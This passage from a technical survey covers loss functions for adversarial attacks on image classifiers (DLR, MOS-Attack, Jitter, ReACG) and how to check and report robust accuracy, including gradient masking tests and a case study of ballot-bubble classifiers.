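Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is better for initialisation and DLR for the main phase. Their claim about DLR is well supported, because DLR, which depends directly on the gap to the runner-up class, beats cross-entropy on all these networks even when the attack doesn't switch between losses.

The first gradient can matter because APGD's first step is twice the size of the budget. Under an L∞ budget, this step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, so the first gradient determines the corner where the rest of the attack starts. DLR can waste this step on separating the runner-up from the third class, whereas cross-entropy always pushes the true class's score down.

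But starting with DLR strengthened the cross-entropy attack on all eight networks, by 0.33 to 1.05 points. If cross-entropy were simply the better start, this should have weakened the attack. Starting with cross-entropy strengthened the DLR attack by a similar amount, 0.18 to 1.10 points. So the benefit seems to come from changing the objective after the first gradient, whichever objective comes first.

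The way APGD tracks its best result may also contribute. It records the highest objective value so far and returns to the image that produced it whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is never negative, whereas DLR is never positive on a correctly classified image. If the program compares DLR values with the initial cross-entropy value, then until the attack succeeds, no later image can count as an improvement and every halving sends the attack back to its starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't mention resetting the recorded value.

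A better experiment would reset it, try the margin gradient and a random direction for the first step, and repeat each attack with several random seeds. It should also include a network with very large logits, such as the neural level sets network, where the first cross-entropy gradient would often be zero.

### Optimising several objectives at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, optimise a small set of perturbations of the same image against several losses together. Their main version uses eight losses: cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, a "boosted" cross-entropy that also rewards raising the leading wrong class, and four formulas from earlier automated searches for loss functions. At each step, the attack

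1. computes every loss on every perturbation,
2. takes each loss's highest value over the set,
3. changes the perturbations so as to raise the lowest of these values, and
4. projects each perturbation back into the budget separately.

Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two losses, and a second scores 0.3 and 0.7. The highest scores for each loss are 0.9 and 0.7, so the attack tries to raise the 0.7, mainly by changing the second perturbation. One perturbation can therefore focus on losses where another scores low.

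Since exact maxima and minima would make the attack jump between losses, Guo and colleagues use smooth versions. With $m$ losses $f_i$, $K$ perturbations $\delta_k$ and a smoothing parameter $\mu$, the attack maximises

$$g = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\right)^{-1}.$$

All losses have equal weight in this formula, but they don't have equal influence, because their values have different ranges.

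The extra losses add little computation, since they all use the same logits. The total computation depends mainly on the number of perturbations. Guo and colleagues ran 50 steps with five perturbations on 17 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The attack's success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than that of APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts.

MOS-Attack practically tied with the best outcome from eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss. It was stronger on ten networks and weaker on seven, never by more than 0.2 points. It used 250 gradient steps per image, compared with 400 for the separate runs.

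Much of the improvement over cross-entropy comes from the particular losses used. When Guo and colleagues combined only the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses with a single perturbation, the attack was weaker than cross-entropy alone on all four networks they tried. Three of the searched formulas did about as well as all eight losses. In the separate runs, one of the searched formulas was also the strongest loss on every network.

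On eight of the 17 networks, the strongest single loss doesn't use the true label. It rewards lowering the highest probability relative to the others, much as Gini impurity does. The likely weakness of Gini impurity is that the attack stops at the decision boundary. This matters less if the attack keeps any misclassified image it passes on the way, which may be why these similar losses do well here.

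*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) blends the outputs of ten attacks over several stages and constrains visual similarity instead of the perturbation's norm, so its results don't isolate the effect of the objective.

### Spreading the search over more wrong classes

Schwinn and colleagues attacked 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks with untargeted DLR and found that most errors fell between a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or planes and ships. Their objective, Jitter, encourages the attack to try other classes without a separate run for each. It first rescales the logits so that the largest absolute value is 10 and applies softmax, which gives probabilities $\hat{z}$. It then maximises

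$$\left\|\hat{z} - e + n\right\|_2,$$

where $e$ is the one-hot true label and $n$ is fresh Gaussian noise at each step.

The noise changes how much weight each wrong class gets. If the probabilities are (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the first class is the true one, the vector without noise is (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05), which gives class 2 more weight than class 3. If the noise is (0, −0.10, 0.15), the vector becomes (−0.30, 0.15, 0.20), and class 3 gets more weight than class 2 for that step. Noise on the wrong classes can't have this effect with cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the true class.

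With 100 steps of APGD, Jitter was stronger than cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on all 19 networks, usually by less than 1.5 points over the best of those three. The biggest gain was on a network that never gave any class a probability above 0.51. On that network, rescaling the logits lowered accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%, replacing cross-entropy with the distance lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each network on 100 images, which gives Jitter a slight advantage.

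Jitter doesn't fully replace targeted attacks. On the MMA network, it left 43.62% accuracy after 1,000 steps, about two percentage points more than Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack left after 900 steps.

The guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) maximises the probability margin plus a weighted squared distance between the clean and perturbed probabilities. The weight on the distance falls to zero during the attack. Early on, any large change in the prediction therefore raises the objective, including a shift towards a class other than the runner-up. Once the weight reaches zero, the attack maximises the margin alone.

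Other methods change the search rather than the objective. Before the attack begins, Output Diversified Sampling gives each logit a random weight and moves the image to increase the weighted sum. Restarts therefore begin with different predictions. Yamamura and colleagues measured output diversity by how much the runner-up class varies during an attack, and designed ReACG to increase it by taking longer moves.

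ReACG moves along the current gradient plus a multiple of its previous direction. In its predecessor, ACG, this multiple sometimes reached about 500, making the new direction almost a copy of the old one. ReACG recalculates the multiple when it is too large. It also keeps its large initial step size for at least 43% of the run, compared with 22% for APGD. With the same objective, ReACG beat both APGD and ACG on more than 90% of 30 defended networks. The runner-up class also varied more, but this doesn't prove that the variation caused the extra errors.

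### Cost and gain

Several of these studies seem to have tested the same CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10. Guo and colleagues and Al-Najjar and Jelasity both measured 70.28% accuracy on it with cross-entropy, and Yamamura and colleagues' network has the same clean accuracy, 92.44%. Melis and colleagues probably used it too, but with only 1,000 images. The Jitter figures come from the MMA network, so they cannot be ranked against the rest.

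| Method | Gradient steps per image | Compared with | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS-Attack, one perturbation | 50 | Cross-entropy, 50 steps | 70.28% → 67.75% |
| Cross-entropy start, then DLR | 100 | DLR, 100 steps | 68.23% → 67.67% |
| The same, stabilised | 100 | DLR, 100 steps | 68.23% → 67.44% |
| ReACG with DLR | 100 | APGD with DLR, 100 steps | 68.30% → 67.80% |
| MOS-Attack, five perturbations | 250 | Cross-entropy, five restarts of 50 steps | 70.09% → 67.51% |
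| DLR aimed at nine classes | up to 900 | DLR, 100 steps | 68.23% → 67.29% |
| AutoAttack (1,000 images) | up to 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | Cross-entropy, 100 steps | 71.4% → 67.8% |
| Jitter (MMA network) | 100 | DLR, 100 steps | 51.29% → 47.85% |

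## Checking and reporting a robustness figure

Measured robust accuracy can be far too high even after several attacks, if the attacks had poor settings or the defence blocked them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Most of the developers had already tested their defence against attacks designed for it, but Tramèr and colleagues found a stronger attack on each of the thirteen, using only known techniques.

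A sound test goes through these steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Give every objective the same number of gradient evaluations, the same restarts and the same starting points.
3. Tune the step size separately for each objective.
4. Run at least one cross-entropy attack and one margin attack.
5. Pool the results by per-image worst case.
6. Look for signs that the attacks failed, adapt the objective to the defence, and pool again.

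### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a claim of robustness is often impossible to disprove without one. For an image classifier, the tester has to state the norm, the budget, the pixel scale and whether any wrong label counts as a success.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not. An adversarial image outside the stated budget may show a practical weakness, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness within that budget.

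### Equal computation, separate tuning

If each objective gets 1,000 gradient evaluations per image, the tester might run each one from five random starts, with 200 steps per start. A targeted attack on nine classes with 100 steps per class uses 900 evaluations, so the fair comparison is an untargeted attack with nine starts of 100 steps. All objectives should use the same random starts. Starting from the clean image would disadvantage KL divergence, because its gradient is zero there.

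The step size needs to be tuned separately for each objective because the best value differs between them. A tester can try values from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget on a hundred or so images, then use the best one for the full run. Tuning on test images is legitimate because an adversarial image is valid however the tester found it.

One of the thirteen defences shows how much these settings matter. It combines several CIFAR-10 networks, and its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues began by changing only the settings of PGD:

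| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 steps | 7% |
| Plus an attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| The same, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, can move a pixel from its original value to the limit only if they all go in the same direction.

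Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that an attack has converged. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to need no more than 100 or 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that needed a million. In the table, going beyond 250 steps made no difference, but new starting points and a different attack still found more errors. An attack can therefore pass the doubling test and still miss errors.

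Running attacks with both cross-entropy and the margin loss is a good minimum because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Very large logits can make cross-entropy attacks fail, as they did on the neural level sets network, while margin attacks can miss errors when several wrong classes compete. If more computation is available, the best addition is usually a margin or DLR attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

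### Pooling the results image by image

Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten images correctly before any attack and gets image 10 wrong. Three attacks give these results:

| Attack | Images fooled | Images still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1–5 | 6–9 | 40% |
| KL divergence | 1–3 | 4–9 | 60% |
| Margin | 3–6 | 1, 2, 7–9 | 50% |
| All three, pooled | 1–6 | 7–9 | 30% |

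The KL attack adds nothing to the pooled result, because cross-entropy fools the same three images and two more. The margin attack is weaker than cross-entropy overall, but it fools image 6, which the others miss. Reporting only the best single attack would give a robustness figure of 40%, even though the tester already has adversarial versions of six images.

Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier still labels image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

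$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x).$$

The left side is the pooled accuracy, 30% here, and the right side is the accuracy under the best single attack, 40%.

Running the margin attack only on images 6–9, as AutoAttack would, gives the same pooled result with less computation. But the tester then doesn't learn that the margin attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, so comparing objectives requires running each on all nine images.

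Pooling needs more care when the classifier's output is random. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised defence misclassified unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time. If an image has a 5% chance of a wrong label on each try, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless attacks will appear to succeed. The tester should classify each attacked image many times and report how often the label is wrong.

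### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack because they are zero, random, or accurate only over a tiny distance.

A defence called k-Winners-Take-All deliberately causes the last of these problems. Each layer keeps only its *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image switch activations on and off, so the logits jump, and the gradient is only informative between one jump and the next. The developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

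These are the main warning signs, with a test for each:

| Warning sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Gradients are exactly zero | Count the zeros in the pixel gradients, then divide the logits by 10 or 100 and repeat the attack |
| Success stops rising with the budget | Run the attack at several budgets and plot the success rate |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | Let every pixel take any valid value |
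| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Run a gradient-free attack and compare the results image by image |
| Objectives disagree widely | Compare the sizes of their gradients and check the attack code |

A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if the success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack must be failing to find some errors. If the success rate levels off instead, that is weaker evidence of the same problem.

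With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can get at most 10% right. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace each image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero.

One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Its developers had cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Accuracy stayed that high because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and using the margin as the attack objective cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class from five starting points, and keeping any adversarial image found during the attack, cut it to below 5%.

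A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack that finds more errors than a white-box one suggests a problem with the gradients, as on the MNIST networks. Carlini and colleagues recommend examining the images on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds. They also warn that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised models, so their failure there doesn't show that the model is robust.

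**Disagreement between objectives.** Tramèr and colleagues expect the success rates of cross-entropy and margin attacks to differ by a few percentage points at most. For one defence, the developers had reported 8.5% for cross-entropy and over 32% for the margin. Their version of PGD multiplied the step size by the gradient itself instead of its sign. On a confident classifier, the cross-entropy gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$, so 100 steps with a step size of 0.01 would move a pixel by at most 0.00001, far less than the budget of 0.1. The margin gradient varies much less in size, which is why the margin attack did better. The gap came from the attack code, so it isn't evidence that the margin is a better objective for standard PGD.

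A defence can pass these tests and still mislead PGD, as the four networks with imbalanced gradients did.

### A two-class example: election ballots

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper is blank or filled. They first used APGD with cross-entropy loss and an L∞ budget that let every pixel take any value. On one vision transformer, CaiT, accuracy stayed at 1.7% even after extensive tuning. The budget allowed the attack to turn any blank bubble into a filled one and vice versa, so the remaining 1.7% were images on which the attack failed to find an adversarial example that existed.

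They then switched to DLR but had to drop its denominator, which needs a third class. This leaves the ordinary margin, so the results they label as DLR are margin results. The altered objective reduced CaiT's accuracy to 0%.

It is odd that the objective made any difference here. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = \log\left(1+e^{m}\right), \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}\,\nabla_x m.$$

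The factor in front of $\nabla_x m$ is always positive, so in exact arithmetic both objectives give the same signed steps. If the two attacks had the same settings, rounding in the softmax probably made the cross-entropy attack fail. A tester could check this by dividing the logits by 10 and repeating the attack.

Kamal and colleagues tuned each attack at the largest budget until accuracy reached zero, then kept those settings for smaller budgets. On CaiT, the L∞ attack needed 1,500 steps, compared with 500 on the other models. Tuning until accuracy reaches zero is a useful minimum check, but settings that work with an unlimited budget may not be the best ones at 16/255. A tester should therefore also tune at the budget they report.

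The same classifier's results show why a plateau doesn't prove gradient masking. Its accuracy was 50.1% at a budget of 8/255 and 49.2% at 64/255, then fell to zero at the unlimited budget. Half of the images were blank bubbles and half were filled. Kamal and colleagues note that at some budgets, models commonly misclassify all the blank bubbles and none of the filled ones. Hiding a large dark mark probably takes a bigger change than creating the appearance of one. Reporting accuracy for each class would show whether this difference between the classes explains the plateau.

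They also printed and scanned the attacked images and passed the scans through a denoising network. At 16/255, two of the classifiers had 0% accuracy on the digital images but 100% on the denoised scans. The attacks don't seem to have taken the printer, scanner or denoiser into account, so the 100% is weak evidence of robustness. If the threat model includes printing, the attack should account for it.

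### Similar loss curves can hide different robustness

Plotting the objective at each step can show whether an attack is making progress, but it doesn't measure robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded cross-entropy over 20 steps of PGD on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grey-scale clothing images. Two of the networks had adversarial training, with different L∞ budgets:

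| Training budget | Final cross-entropy, attack budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule contrasts the similar losses with the gap of almost 60 percentage points in the last column. But the losses come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies are also close. The comparison mainly shows that results at one budget are a poor guide to results at another. Comparing loss curves at 0.2 would be a fairer test of whether loss tracks robustness.

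Even at a single budget, average loss can be misleading, because two networks with the same average can make different numbers of errors. Suppose a two-class network has a cross-entropy of 0.4 on each of ten attacked images. It classifies all ten correctly, because an error requires a cross-entropy above 0.69. A second two-class network has a cross-entropy of 0.05 on eight of the images and 1.8 on the other two. Its average is also 0.4, but it gets two images wrong.

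The 68.24% may itself be too high. Durgule tested the network with the kind of attack used to train it, 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, adding only three restarts. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to its training attack, for instance by masking its gradients. In Durgule's tests at 0.1, gradients near the start of the attack also changed direction much more on this network (average cosine similarity 0.20) than on the other (0.76). This difference doesn't prove masking, but a margin attack and a gradient-free attack would be worth adding.

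### Adapting the objective to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. AutoAttack figures on the RobustBench leaderboard are easy to compare because every network faces the same four attacks, but this also means that the attacks aren't tailored to any network. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied and that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

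"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" mainly recommends that objectives be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes the attack more successful. One defence studied in the paper has a separate detector for each class. In one version, the classifier chooses the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and a wrong class scores 3. Raising these scores to 8 and 7 increases the objective from 3 to 7, but the classifier still chooses the true class.

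Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that was set to reject 5% of clean images. They chose a target class and maximised its score minus the highest other score. Once the target was ahead, they raised its score further so that the defence wouldn't reject the image. Repeating this for every wrong class reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Another defence changes both training and classification. Each class has a fixed point in feature space, and the network chooses the class whose point is closest to the image's features. The developers treated the negative distances as logits and attacked the network using cross-entropy as the objective. The highest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, a gap large enough for the wrong classes' probabilities to round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

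Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then based their attack on the rule the defence uses to choose a label. They minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's point in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Feature matching can help when the attack also has to evade a detector. Tramèr and colleagues tested a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits change more than they would for a clean image. It can catch both PGD, which tends to produce unusually confident mistakes, and attacks that minimize the change to the image, which stop very close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the attacked image's logits to those of a clean image from another class. When they averaged this objective over random noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none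 of the images.

Consistency is a useful guide when choosing an objective, but an inconsistent objective can still produce a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked three networks that vote on the label by averaging their probabilities and maximising cross-entropy. This objective isn't consistent, because two networks are enough to decide the label, but it still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. They recommend starting with a simple attack and adding complexity only if it fails.

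### What a report must state

Another team can repeat a test only if the report gives:

- the norm, budget, pixel scale, attack goal and what the attacker knows;
- the exact network weights, any processing of the images and the number format;
- the test images and the clean accuracy;
- each objective's formula, including any rescaling of the logits and whether it uses the true or the predicted label;
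- the optimiser, number of steps, step sizes, restarts, starting points and random seeds;
- whether the attack keeps its last image or any misclassified image along the way;
- the accuracy under each attack and the pooled accuracy.

Code and weights matter because a written description rarely covers every detail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) evaluated ten detection methods and reimplemented seven because their developers hadn't released the code. Carlini and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them. They recommend including a simple script that runs the whole defence on an image.

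The report should also include the outcome for every image, so that others can add their own attacks to the pool. In the ten-image example, the accuracies alone, 40% for cross-entropy and 50% for the margin, would allow any pooled accuracy from 0% to 40%. Publishing the adversarial images is even better, because anyone can then check that they stay within the budget and are misclassified.

A figure from 1,000 images also has sampling error. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, compared with one point for 10,000 images. A difference of half a point between two defences on separate samples of 1,000 is therefore not meaningful. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a new defence with the lowest accuracy that anyone has since measured for the earlier one. If a later attack reduced the earlier defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the comparison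 would use 80%.

### Why the pooled figure is only an upper bound

If a classifier's output isn't random, adding an attack to the pool can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. In the ten-image example, images 7, 8 and 9 may have adversarial versions that all three attacks missed. Ruling this out would require checking every perturbation within the budget, which is almost always impossible.

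Restarts reduce this uncertainty slowly if the remaining errors are hard to find. Suppose each random start has a 1% chance of finding an adversarial version of image 7. Five starts would miss it 95% of the time, and 100 starts would miss it 37% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues faced the same uncertainty with the detector-per-class defence, which still had 37% accuracy after their attack. They thought a much lower figure unlikely because both the defence and the attack were simple, they saw no sign of gradient masking, and using 200 steps and ten restarts had lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. But they acknowledged that their evaluation was still empirical.

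Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For some networks, a verification method can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. If it proved this for images 7 and 8, the true robust accuracy on the ten images would be either 20% or 30%. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover only the images checked and often require too much computation to be practical, even for networks of modest size.
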